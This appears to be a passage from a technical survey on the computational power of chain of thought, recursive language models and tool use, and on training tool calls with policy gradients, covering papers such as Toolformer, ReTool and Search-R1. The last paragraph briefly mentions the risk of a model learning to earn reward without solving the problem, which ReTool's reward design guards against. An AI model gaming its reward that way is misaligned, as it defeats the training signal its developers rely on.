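TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

Here CoT stands for chain of thought, and CoT(t) is the class of questions the network can answer. TIME(t) contains the questions a Turing machine can answer in about t steps. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a fixed number of internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time.

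The gain depends on how much the network writes:

- About log n tokens add little. The network stays within L, the class of questions that a machine can answer with a working memory of about log n cells.
- About n tokens let it track any machine with a fixed number of states across the whole input.
- If the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of n, the network can answer exactly the questions in P.

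The lower bound is proved by having the network simulate a Turing machine. For each step of the machine, the network writes a token that records the new state, the symbol the machine wrote and the direction its head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the network adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position. It then finds the last step at which the head was there and reads the symbol from that step's token. The construction assumes small changes to the standard design and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on earlier ones.

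This record never gets shorter, so a computation of a million steps has to keep a million tokens in the context. A plain model with a window of S tokens can answer only questions in TIME(S²), again ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Call and return

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) give the model two extra operations and prove what more it can compute with them. The program around the network keeps a stack of contexts, and the network reads only the top one.

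- **Call.** The network writes a subtask between two markers. The program suspends the current context and puts a new one on top that contains only the subtask.
- **Return.** The network writes an answer between two other markers. The program deletes the top context, including all its working, and adds the answer to the context below. A return from the bottom context ends the run.

The paper distinguishes local space, the length of the longest context in the stack, from global space, the total length of all the contexts. Only the local space has to fit in the window, because the program can store suspended contexts elsewhere.

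One of the paper's puzzles shows how this works. Some scientists are deciding whether to join a project, and the conditions involve three of them:

1. Alice joins or Carol does not.
2. Alice does not join or Carol does.
3. Alice joins or Carol joins.
4. Alice does not join or Carol does not.
5. Carol does not join or Eve does not.

A backtracking search settles one person at a time and goes back when a condition fails. With one context for each partial choice, a run could look like this:

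```
root: can all five conditions hold?
  call: Alice in
    call: Alice in, Carol in      condition 4 fails, return No
    call: Alice in, Carol out     condition 2 fails, return No
    return No
  call: Alice out
    call: Alice out, Carol in     condition 1 fails, return No
    call: Alice out, Carol out    condition 3 fails, return No
    return No
  return No
```

The run opens seven contexts but never has more than three on the stack. By the time the network starts on the case without Alice, only the answer "No" remains from the first branch. With 20 variables, a search could need about two million contexts, but never more than 21 at once. A single transcript of the same search would contain the text of all two million.

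In the basic model, a new context would not contain the five conditions, and the parent's context would not record what it had asked. For puzzles like this one, Yang and colleagues therefore start every context with the original problem and keep the subtask's description next to its answer.

### Why short contexts are enough

The main theorem of Yang and colleagues also covers the many computations that, unlike this puzzle, do not seem to divide naturally into subtasks. For any S that is at least the input length n, a recursive model can answer every question that a Turing machine can answer in time 2^O(S), using contexts whose length is only proportional to S.

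The proof finds subtasks in any computation by asking about single moments in it. It uses functions such as these:

- State(t) is the machine's state after t steps.
- Position(t) is the location of its head.
- Cell(t, p) is the symbol in cell p of the tape.

To compute State(t), a context makes calls to find the state at step t − 1 and the symbol then under the head. It looks up the machine's rule for that combination and returns the new state. To compute Cell(t, p), a context makes a call to find where the head was at step t − 1. If the head was not at p, the cell has not changed, so the context calls Cell(t − 1, p). If the head was at p, the rule gives the symbol the machine wrote. At t = 0, the answers come directly from the input.

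Each context contains the input, the numbers t and p, and a few returned answers, but never the whole tape. In binary, a step number of about a billion takes only 30 digits, and in general, numbering 2^(cS) steps takes about cS digits. The contexts can therefore be exponentially shorter than the computation.

If the contexts can grow as any fixed power of n, a plain model stays within P, while a recursive model can answer every question in EXPTIME, the class of questions a computer can answer in exponential time. Theorists have proved that P and EXPTIME differ, so this gain does not depend on an unproved assumption.

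The construction is extremely wasteful, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The stack can grow as deep as the number of steps in the computation, so the program may have to store exponentially many suspended contexts. It also makes the same calls repeatedly. For a machine that runs for T steps, the bound on the number of calls grows as 4^T, which is about a trillion for 20 steps. Storing and reusing answers would avoid most of the repetition, but the basic model cannot do this.

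Recursion also does not shorten the input. A call that needs the whole input must still fit it in its context, so recursion does not make it easier to find one sentence in a long document. The recursive language model from the previous section avoids this problem by keeping the prompt in a variable and searching it with code.

### Why a summary is weaker

An agent that summarises its context can also work for an unlimited time in a limited window, but its context must always fit in S tokens. A computer with memory proportional to S could therefore simulate the whole process by storing only the current context at each step. This means the agent can answer only questions in SPACE(S), those that a machine can answer with about S cells of memory.

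Yang and colleagues prove that this ceiling applies to every method that keeps its work in a single context. It also applies to recursion with a fixed maximum depth, because a fixed number of contexts still takes memory proportional to S. It does not apply to a deep stack, because exponentially many suspended contexts can be stored outside the window with their full text.

If S can grow as any fixed power of n, summarising reaches PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with that much memory, and deep recursion reaches EXPTIME. Theorists widely believe that PSPACE is the smaller class but have not proved it. Summarising provably cannot go beyond PSPACE, but the claim that deep recursion does so depends on this belief.

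Most practical systems use only one or two levels of calls, which in this model gives them no more power in principle than a perfect summariser. However, everything the controlling program stores during a call counts toward this limit, and many real harnesses can save variables and files of almost any size.

Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* that what a network can compute with a tool depends on how much the tool can store. They study networks that carry a fixed amount of memory from one token to the next. If the tool also has a fixed amount of memory, and exchanges only a fixed set of commands and replies with the network, a slightly larger network could do the same job alone. The larger network needs about log₂ M extra bits of memory to replace a tool with M possible memory states. But if the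 tool is an unlimited tape that the network can read, write and move along, the two together can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. These results are about recurrent networks, but a transformer with a fixed window also has only a finite number of possible contexts.

### Tools and a limited number of tokens

A tool with fixed memory can still save a lot of work. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, compare the transcripts a model can produce with and without a tool. They count a transcript as reachable if its probability is above some small threshold.

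Their first proof uses a random function that only the tool can compute. If the function's output has m bits, a model without the tool can only guess it, with a 2^−m chance of being right, or about 10^−77 for 256 bits. The proof is sound, but it applies better to tools that supply information the model lacks than to a Python interpreter, whose computations the model could in principle do itself.

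Lin and Xu compare the tokens a model needs to write a program with the tokens it needs to write out the steps itself. A program that checks every number up to ten million takes a few dozen tokens. Writing out the checks takes at least ten million, which is more than the model's context window can hold. For a context window of any size, some problems have too many steps to write out but can be solved by a program that fits. This assumes that the model can write a correct program and that the program's output is short.

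### Counting the cost of a split

How a system divides its work also affects how quickly the computation it needs grows. In *Position*, Meyerson and Qiu (2025) propose measuring that computation in runs of the model. They count m × n for each token produced, where m is the model's size and n is the number of tokens it reads.

One example is a program with k functions of equal length and b bugs. In the wasteful approach, one agent finds a bug and another rewrites the whole program to fix it, and both reread all the earlier versions of the program each time. In the focused approach, the agents look at one function at a time, and the second rewrites only the functions that have bugs. This reduces the computation needed to fix the bugs by a factor of about b × k², which is 100,000 for 100 functions and 10 bugs. A factor of 10 comes from not rereading old versions, which doesn't require delegation,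 and the remaining factor of 10,000 comes from working on one function at a time instead of all 100.

Meyerson and Qiu describe their analysis as deliberately loose. It assumes that every function has a complete and correct specification and that every bug is inside a single function. Bugs caused by how functions interact would break the second assumption.

Storage can also reduce the number of calls. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses a computation of size n in which the context holds C items and outside storage holds M. The smallest possible number of model calls grows as n²/(C + M) + n. If n is a million and C is 10,000, the same model would need about 100 million calls without storage and about 2 million with room for the other 990,000 items, ignoring constant factors.

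### What a trained model finds

The constructions for transformers and recursive models show that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them, as with the small multiplication networks of Bai and colleagues.

The theorems also assume that every call returns the right answer. If each call is right 99.9% of the time and one mistake ruins the result, a run of 1,000 calls succeeds about 37% of the time. Yang and colleagues point out that a single transcript of the same length has the same problem. Recursion has a small advantage here because returning from a call deletes its faulty intermediate steps before they can affect the rest of the run, although the call still returns the wrong answer.

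They tested recursion on logic puzzles like the one above. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on examples of backtracking from puzzles with up to 30 conditions. It then solved 98% of the easy puzzles, 95% of the medium ones and 64% of the hard ones, which had 31 to 50 conditions. The much larger Qwen3-235B, with ordinary prompting, scored 88.0%, 64.8% and 51.4%. Guessing would give 50%. Only the small model was trained on backtracking, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the separate contexts.

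The second experiment makes a fairer comparison. Yang and colleagues trained three copies of a tiny 3.18-million-weight network to work out who wins from positions in 4×4 Go. All three learned from proofs produced by the same solver. One was given each proof as a single long transcript, another worked in one context but erased finished parts (a method called PENCIL), and the third used calls and returns. The main test counted a proof as correct only if the network predicted every token in it, each time given the correct preceding text.

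| Method | Proofs like those in training | Longer proofs | Most tokens visible at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single transcript | 73.4% | 1.0% | 16,356 |
| PENCIL | 71.0% | 5.6% | 595 |
| Calls and returns | 91.8% | 38.5% | 54 |

The recursive version's contexts were far shorter, but it didn't use less text in total. On the longer proofs, it averaged 9,876 tokens, against 6,956 for the single transcript. All three networks named the right winner over 96% of the time on positions like those in training, so a correct final answer is weak evidence that a network has learned the search.

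Shorter contexts may also change which rule a network learns. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* tests this with small networks that evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit. One network received the full transcript of each evaluation, and the other received only the context of the current subtask. With enough training data, both were almost perfect on new expressions of the same kind. The paper also proves that recursion can at most modestly reduce the number of training examples needed for this task, because a network given the full transcript needs only a few extra layers to find the relevant part.

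The difference appeared on evaluations longer than any in training:

| Length compared with the training limit | Current subtask only | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| Over 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

At the longest lengths, the network with the full transcript did about as well as guessing one of ten digits. The researchers attribute this to shortcuts that a full transcript offers. In one test, they arranged the training data so that a number returned deep inside the evaluation always matched the final answer, and the network with the full transcript learned to copy that number. When the match no longer held, it still gave the copied number 92.7% of the time and was right only 7.0% of the time. The recursive network, which could not see the number at that point, was right 87.3% of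 the time. A recursive network can reuse a subtask it has learned inside any larger problem, but this does not carry over to new kinds of subtask. Its accuracy also fell on the longest runs because some individual contexts were longer than any in training.

These networks were tiny, and the researchers divided the tasks into subtasks for them. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) let a larger model find its own subtasks. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B by rewarding successful attempts at short tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. When the model ran as a recursive language model, its scores on the long versions rose along with its training scores. Without a harness, it often learned the short tasks faster, but much less of the improvement carried over to the long ones. The recursive system also did best when the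 subject changed between training and testing, for example from judging writing style to judging mathematics problems.

Their explanation is that a long task can consist entirely of short, familiar calls. The system writes almost the same program as before, but the program makes more calls. The results fit this explanation, since successful runs on long tasks closely resembled training runs and the sub-calls were about as accurate as before. But success on longer inputs also depended on the method the model had learned. When a program could solve the whole task, a harness with code but no sub-calls also did well on longer inputs. On tasks that required reading every item, an agent that started sub-agents one request at a time had often learned to read a fixed portion of the data or to write out long lists itself, and neither method worked on longer inputs.

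Training with tools can also extend the range of problems that a model solves. Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B to use Python while solving mathematics problems, then gave it 256 attempts at each of 512 hard competition problems. Only the trained model solved 15.4% of the problems, and only the original Qwen3-8B, working in text alone, solved another 1.8%. Even on the problems least suited to computation, the trained model was ahead by about 9%. The original model had not received the extra training, which could account for some of the gain. But Lin and Xu cite earlier evidence that similar training without tools tends to improve a model's first attempt, not the range of problems it can solve in many attempts.

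## Why gradients stop at a call

A model that uses tools has to learn when to make a call and what to write in it. Backpropagation, the method used in pretraining, cannot trace an error back through a tool call, so when the final answer is wrong, it cannot compute how the request should have changed.

### A chain of derivatives

Suppose a weight w affects a number a inside the network, a affects b, and b affects the loss L. Backpropagation multiplies the effects along the way:

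dL/dw = dL/db × db/da × da/dw

If the three factors are 0.5, −2 and 3, the product is −3, so raising w by 0.001 lowers the loss by about 0.003. A real network has a huge number of such paths, and backpropagation adds up their products efficiently. If any factor on a path is zero, that path's product is zero.

Schulman, Heess and colleagues point out in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) that backpropagation is enough only when the loss is a deterministic, differentiable function of the weights. Pretraining meets this condition because the text already exists, so the network samples nothing and the loss is computed directly from the probabilities it assigns to that text.

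Suppose a developer wants to train a model to use a calculator, based only on the error in its final answer. The weights affect that answer through the token probabilities, the sampled request, the calculator and its result, and the gradient is blocked at two points along this path.

**Sampling.** Suppose the network gives the digit "6" a probability of 0.70 at one point in the request. The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "6" if the number is below 0.70. A tiny change in a weight might move that threshold to 0.7001. Almost every draw still gives the same token, so the derivative is zero. In the rare case that the draw falls between the two thresholds, the token jumps from another digit to "6", and no derivative exists. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) sets the gradient of any sampling operation to zero. Always taking the most likely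 token has the same problem, since the output stays constant until one token overtakes another.

A calculator takes a string as input, and a string cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount. Changing the first factor in `123456 * 789012` to 123457 raises the product by 789,012, and deleting the asterisk produces something else entirely. Similarly, changing a word in a search query returns either the same documents or different ones. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason developers cannot train a model and a search engine end to end by gradient descent.

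A sub-agent doesn't avoid the second problem, even though it is itself a neural network. It reads and writes sampled text, and gradients can't pass through the sampling.

### What human text leaves out

If the training text contained tool calls, next-token training could teach a model to make them without any derivative of the tool, because each call would be one more string to predict. But most human writing records only results. An article gives a town's population without the search that found it, and a textbook prints the product of two numbers without the calculator keystrokes.

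Such text can even make the network less likely to call a tool. Training on "123,456 × 789,012 = 97,408,265,472" makes it more likely to write a 9 straight after the equals sign. The probabilities at each position add up to 1, so every other token becomes less likely there, including one that would open a calculator request.

Some documents come closer, such as recorded terminal sessions with commands and their output, but developers have mostly had to produce the missing examples themselves. According to *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), early methods trained models on synthetic or filtered trajectories, and newer open models get dedicated pretraining for agent work. *MaskSearch* (2025) blanks out passages in ordinary text and has the model search for what belongs there. In one version, a more advanced system first writes example searches for the model to imitate.

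Imitation requires examples of good calls. If nobody knows which request would have led to the right answer, the only way to find out is to try requests during training and check the results.

### A gradient that goes around the tool

Each complete attempt is a trajectory τ, with a reward R(τ) that might be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model with weights θ produces τ with probability P(τ; θ), so its expected reward is a sum over all possible trajectories:

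J(θ) = Σ P(τ; θ) R(τ)

The tokens in any one trajectory change in jumps, but the probability of that trajectory changes smoothly with the weights. Its reward is a fixed number, because the trajectory already includes everything that the model and the tools wrote. The gradient therefore falls only on the probabilities:

∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇P(τ; θ)

Nobody can compute this sum, because it has far too many terms. To estimate it from a few attempts, each term has to carry the weight P(τ; θ), which is how often the model produces that attempt. The derivative of a logarithm supplies it, since ∇log P = ∇P / P, and so ∇P = P ∇log P. Substituting gives:

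∇J = Σ P(τ; θ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ; θ) = E[R(τ) ∇log P(τ; θ)]

E stands for the average over the model's attempts. To estimate ∇J, we run the model once, record the reward, and multiply it by how much a change in each weight would affect the log-probability of that run. The result varies from run to run, but its average is exactly ∇J, so the estimate is unbiased. In reinforcement learning this is called the policy gradient. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) lists its other names, including the score-function estimator, the likelihood-ratio method and REINFORCE.

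The formula contains no derivative of R, so, as Schulman and colleagues note, the steps after the sampled choice can be discontinuous and their mathematical form can be unknown. The training program only has to run the tool and record the result.

The estimator requires that the probabilities change smoothly with the weights and that a change in the weights not alter which outcomes are possible. Mohamed and colleagues show how it fails when the second condition is broken, using a number drawn uniformly between 0 and θ. The number's average is θ/2, so the true gradient is ½, but the estimator gives −½. A language model normally meets the second condition because it gives every token at least a tiny probability. A sampler that discards unlikely tokens can violate this condition, and it also prevents the model from making any call that starts with a discarded token.

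### Only the model's own tokens enter the sum

Let yₜ be the tokens that the model wrote in a trajectory and oₖ the results that the tools returned. The probability of the whole trajectory is a product:

P(τ; θ) = Π π(yₜ | text so far; θ) × Π q(oₖ | request, state of the world)

Here π is the network's probability for a token, and q is the probability that the tool returns a particular result. The logarithm turns the products into sums. Since q does not depend on the weights, its derivative is zero and it drops out:

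∇log P(τ; θ) = Σ ∇log π(yₜ | text so far; θ)

In the calculator example, this sum has a term for every token of the request and the final sentence. The result `97408265472` has no term of its own, but it still affects the sum because it is part of the "text so far" when the model writes its answer and because it helps determine the reward.

The same rule covers sub-agents. If a sub-agent runs on frozen weights, its reply counts as tool output. If it shares the weights in training, its tokens also depend on θ and belong in the sum. (Sharing out one reward among several agents brings further difficulties.)

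The training program marks each token with a 1 if the model wrote it and a 0 if a tool did. It multiplies the reward by the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens marked 1, then backpropagates the result through the network as in pretraining. The derivatives never have to pass through the tool.

Jin and colleagues tested how much this marking matters by training Qwen2.5-7B, with and without it, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They rewarded only final answers that matched the reference exactly. The average score over seven sets of questions was 0.431 with the marking and 0.343 without it. Without the marking, a successful run also trains the model to predict the passages that the search engine returned.

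Gradient methods can therefore teach a model to use tools. One run gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected reward, but the estimate is noisy, it depends on the model happening to try a useful call, and each sample requires a complete run. Popular training algorithms also accept some bias in exchange for stability. PPO, which Jin and colleagues used by default, learns from runs made with slightly older weights and limits how much any token can change the update.

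### One useful call in a thousand attempts

A small example shows how bad the noise can be. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 if it calls the calculator and 0 if it doesn't, and it makes the call with probability p = 0.001. A single adjustable number θ sets this probability through p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The derivative of log p is then 1 − p, or 0.999. These are the possible estimates from one attempt:

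| What the model does | Probability | Reward | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the call | 0.001 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Answers without it | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |

The mean of the estimate is 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999, which is the true gradient. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean:

0.001 × 0.999² − 0.000999² ≈ 0.000997

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 0.0316, or 32 times the mean. In general the ratio is √((1 − p)/p), so it grows as the call gets rarer.

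On average, one attempt in 1,000 contains the call. Averaging N attempts divides the standard deviation of the gradient estimate by √N, so after 1,000 attempts it is still about as large as the gradient. Reducing it to a tenth of the gradient takes about 100,000 attempts. A batch of 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of containing no call, in which case every estimate is zero and the weights don't change.

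When the model does make the call, the update is large. With a step size of 1, a single success raises p from 0.001 to about 0.0027, so the next success should take only about 370 attempts. This kind of training can look stuck for a long time and then improve quickly.

A common way to reduce the noise is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from the reward. This leaves the average of the estimate unchanged, and Schulman and colleagues say that using the mean reward as the baseline generally reduces the variance substantially. Here the mean reward is only 0.001, so subtracting it hardly helps, and the ratio stays at about 32. A baseline of 0.999 would remove the noise in this example, since every failure would then push the model towards its only alternative. But to choose that number, we would have to know in advance that the untried call earns a reward of 1. A language model also has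 a vast number of alternatives at each step, most of them useless.

Learning is slow even without sampling noise. With the exact gradient and a step size of 1, p takes about 1,000 updates to reach one half, because the gradient is p(1 − p), which starts out tiny.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that exact gradients can also lead a model away from the best behaviour for a while. In its example, the model starts with probability 1/6 on the best response and 1/3 on a second response that also earns a reward. The rest is spread over responses that earn nothing. The gradient for each response is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. While the average is low, the second response gains faster because the model already gives it twice as often. The expected reward rises, but the probability of the best response becomes exponentially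 small before the model can settle near the optimum. A model that often earns a reward by estimating could similarly lose a rarer habit of calling the calculator.

### Calls that all have to be right

Many tasks need a series of correct calls. If each of k calls is right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the run, the chance of success is pᵏ:

| Chance that each call is right | Number of calls | Runs per success | Standard deviation divided by mean |
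|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 20 | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 64 | about 850 | 29 |

The last column is for the gradient that adjusts any one call while the others stay fixed. Ten calls, each of which the model gets right half the time, are therefore about as hard to learn from as one call that it makes once in 1,000 attempts. The table assumes that errors are independent and that the model cannot recover from them. Real agents can often read an error message and try again, which improves the odds.

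A run of 64 calls, as in the last row, is realistic. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of training methods, cites a software-repair setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run. At 850 runs per success, each success would take about 111 million tokens. A pretraining text of 131,000 tokens gives the network an error to learn from at nearly every token, while a run of the same length may produce only a single 0 or 1.

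Simple methods also apply that single number equally to every token in the run. In Zhang's example, the model makes a wrong call at turn 3, and dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty as the mistake. These errors average out over many runs, because good actions appear more often in successful runs, but the averaging takes more runs when each run is longer.

If a task takes ten calls and each is right half the time, a model that could check every call before moving on would need about 20 tries in total, compared with 1,024 complete runs if it could check only the final result. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a general result of this kind. If the reward arrives only at the end, any method may in the worst case need a number of reward checks that grows exponentially with the length of the text. A reward that verifies the text after every token can avoid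 this. Such checks are hard to find for tool use, since it is often unclear until much later whether a search was a good idea.

### When no attempt succeeds

If the model never makes a useful call, the gradient estimate is zero in every run. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studied this situation with a puzzle instead of a tool. The model receives a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph, where ten paths of ten nodes lead out from the centre, and has to write the path to a given end point. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, did not solve it in its initial attempts.

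Prakash and Buvanesh tried a basic policy-gradient method and three others meant to help when rewards are rare. The model's success rate stayed at zero with all four. On an easier star with three paths of three nodes, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%, it learned the task with all four methods.

Two of the methods were supposed to give feedback on individual steps. They estimated a step's value by generating several continuations from before and after it and comparing the success rates. When every continuation fails, both rates are zero and so is the feedback. Prakash and Buvanesh then had stronger models produce the continuations for one method. At least half of the steps now received some feedback, but the trained model still failed and often ended up repeating characters. The researchers suspect that the stronger models behaved too differently from the model being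 trained.

The same basic algorithm eventually learned the hard puzzle when half of the practice problems were easier ones, stars with five paths of five nodes. Two other kinds of easy puzzle didn't help, because they taught the model habits that don't solve the hard one. With two paths of five nodes, it learned to explore only two branches, and with five paths of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly.

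Theory also links learning time to the starting model. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that, for algorithms that learn by sampling from a pretrained model, the minimum running time depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the model already gives to good answers.

Practitioners run into the same barrier. In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on this kind of training, Verma (2026) tells readers whose reward is stuck at zero to check whether rewards vary within a group of attempts and whether the code that extracts the answer works. In one of Verma's own projects, a model with 14 billion weights trained stably on bugs in whole software repositories but did not learn to fix them, and Verma had it learn from a teacher model instead.

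### Making the choice soft

Researchers have also tried to repair the broken chain. One approach, called a relaxation, replaces the sampled token with a blend of the possible tokens. If the network gives "6" a probability of 0.7 and "7" a probability of 0.3, the next stage receives 70% of the numbers that represent "6" plus 30% of those for "7". The blend changes smoothly with the network's weights, so it has a derivative. Another neural network can process the blend, but a calculator can't, because it needs a definite digit.

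A straight-through estimate avoids that problem by passing on a real token, so the calculator receives a valid request, and treating the sampling step as smooth only when calculating derivatives. Those derivatives belong to a different computation from the one that took place, so the estimate is generally biased. The method also still needs a derivative from the calculator, because it smooths only the sampling step.

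Schulman and colleagues point out that differentiating through a function fails when it is a step function. Suppose a tool returns 1 if its input is above zero and 0 otherwise, and the input is θ plus random noise from a standard bell curve. At θ = 0, the tool returns 1 half the time. Raising θ to 0.01 increases this to 50.4%, so the true gradient is about 0.4. But the tool's output is flat on both sides of zero, so its derivative is 0 for practically every input. An estimate based on that derivative is 0 every time, so repeated sampling doesn't reveal the error. The policy gradient is noisy but averages to the correct 0.4.

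### A learned stand-in for the tool

When a tool has no derivative, a neural network that imitates it can supply one during training. Jacovi, Hadash and colleagues (2019), in *Neural network gradient-based learning of black-box function interfaces*, trained small systems this way. One task was to answer questions such as "is 7.5 greater than 8.2?" One network extracted the two numbers and the comparison. A second network stood in for the comparison function and predicted its result, which let the error in the final answer flow back to the first network. The stand-in was trained on correct results from the real function, which replaced it after training.

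Trained on only 250 questions, this system got 96.6% right, while a network of the same design that learned the whole task from answers alone got 53.3%. On another task, adding up handwritten digits, the system needed far fewer updates than a reinforcement learning agent. The method also worked with an imperfect stand-in. In a task that used four digits to look up a value in a table, the stand-in was right about 70% of the time, but the first network still learned to read the digits, and the complete system scored 95% once it had the real table.

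The difficulties came from training two networks that depend on each other. Jacovi and colleagues tried three schedules on questions about a table of data:

- They trained the stand-in beforehand and then froze it. It had practised on inputs unlike those that the first network went on to produce, and the final system scored 17%.
- When both networks learned together from the start, the first one initially sent nonsense to the function, so the stand-in had little useful to learn from. The score was 69%.
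- Training the stand-in beforehand and then continuing to train both raised the score to 98%.

A stand-in can also become too confident. As its probabilities approach 0 or 1, its derivatives shrink, and the first network stops learning even if its outputs are still wrong. The researchers had to penalize the stand-in for high confidence.

They limited the method to tasks that need a single function and left sequences of calls for later work. The method also suits simple functions best. A useful stand-in for a search engine would have to predict which documents a query returns, and one for a Python interpreter would have to predict the output of any program the model might write. Building either could be harder than the task the tool was meant to solve.

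### Building the computer into the network

The tool can also be built into the network, using only operations that have derivatives. Neural Turing machines, which Graves, Wayne and Danihelka introduced in 2014, give a network a memory that it reads and writes at all locations at once, with a different weight for each. In principle, such a network can learn whole algorithms from examples. *Augmenting Language Models With Composable Differentiable Libraries* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2024) describes these machines as exceptionally hard to train.

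In their own design, the network doesn't have to learn the algorithms. They translate existing programs into fixed operations with derivatives and attach this library to a language model. With a multiplication table, for example, if the network is certain that the factors are 2 and 4, the lookup returns 8. If it puts 90% on 2 and 10% on 3 for the first factor, it gets 90% of the entry for 8 and 10% of the entry for 12. Training can then use the error in the answer to adjust those percentages, even if nobody has labelled the correct inputs.

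Saldyt and Kambhampati added such a library to LLaMA 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, and trained it only on final answers. The model learned to use a calculator perfectly for numbers below 128 within nine passes through the training data. It did much worse at sorting the letters of a string, with 36.5% correct for strings of 8 letters and 33.4% for 12, even though the library already contained a correct sorting program. That program has 42 instructions and often runs for hundreds of steps, and each step acts as another layer that backpropagation must pass through.

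The number of steps may not be the main cause of the poor sorting. In a separate test on Fibonacci numbers, a minimal network's accuracy was 46.4% with 32 steps but 100% with 48. Saldyt and Kambhampati attribute the poor sorting mostly to the difficulty of extracting single letters from tokens that can contain several.

The design also runs every program in the library on each attempt and weights the results by how strongly the network favours each program. This is harmless for arithmetic, but a harness cannot send an email with a weight of 30%. It is also impossible to translate the current contents of the web into a fixed set of operations. Saldyt and Kambhampati still leave a role for ordinary tools. They suggest training a network with a lookup table, which is easy to learn from, and then replacing the table with a conventional calculator that takes the same inputs and handles larger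 numbers.

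## Teaching one model to use tools

Ordinary next-token training can teach a model to make tool calls if the training text contains good ones. Developers can produce such text by testing calls the model proposes and keeping the good ones, or by collecting trajectories that succeeded. If they can check final answers, they can also let the model try calls during training and reward the attempts that succeed.

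### Keeping the calls that help

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) started with ordinary web text and GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion weights. They wrote a few example calls for each of five tools and had the model insert similar calls into the text. They then ran every call and kept those whose results made the next few tokens easier to predict.

To measure this, they used a weighted version of the pretraining loss:

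L(z) = −Σ wⱼ log p(xⱼ | z, earlier text)

Here z is extra text placed in front of the passage. The weights wⱼ are 5/15, 4/15, 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15 for the five tokens after the call, and zero for later ones. L⁺ is the loss when z contains the call and its result. L⁻ is the loss with no call or with the call but no result, whichever is lower. The filter keeps a call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

One of the paper's examples is the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." The model inserts a call to compute 400 / 1400 just before "29", and the calculator returns 0.29. Suppose the model gives "29" a probability of 0.02 with no call, 0.05 with the call alone and 0.9 with the result, and the later tokens don't change. (These probabilities are made up.) The negative logarithms are 3.91, 3.00 and 0.11, so:

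L⁻ − L⁺ = (3.00 − 0.11) × 5/15 ≈ 0.96

The threshold for the calculator was 0.5, so this call stays. It would fail the default threshold of 1.0, which requires the next token to become about 20 times as likely if no other token's probability changes.

A call can lower the loss without being useful. In a text that began "Catch this fast train to success!", the model searched Wikipedia for "fast train success" and got a passage about a 1971 single. The call still scored 0.92, and the filter removed it only because the threshold for searches was 1.0. For comparison, a question about the length of the Nile scored 2.08.

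A stricter threshold leaves fewer examples. For the calculator, 3,680 examples remained at a threshold of 0.5, 994 at 1.0 and 138 at 2.0. Finding a few thousand required processing more than a million documents.

Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls. Its score on ASDiv, a set of math word problems, rose from 7.5% to 40.4%. GPT-3, about 25 times larger, scored 14.0%. But the model generated each call independently, so the training text had no examples of one call using another's result, or of a second search after a poor first one.

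### Imitating whole trajectories

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started with written solutions to mathematics problems and used a language model to replace the manual calculations with code and the code's output. It discarded solutions with formatting errors or wrong final answers, then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the rest. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 26.7% to 40.9%.

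Checking the final answer doesn't remove unnecessary calls from the training examples, so the model learns to imitate those too. It can also overfit to the examples' format. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026), Hao, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, on trajectories in one call format and then tested it on unfamiliar tools. When the tools used the same format, its average score fell from 31.6 to 24.1. When they required a different format, it fell from 26.0 to zero.

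### Rewarding the final answer

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own trajectories through the policy gradient, and the reward can be simple. Feng and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. They gave no reward for code that runs, to reduce the risk that the model would learn to earn reward without solving the problem.

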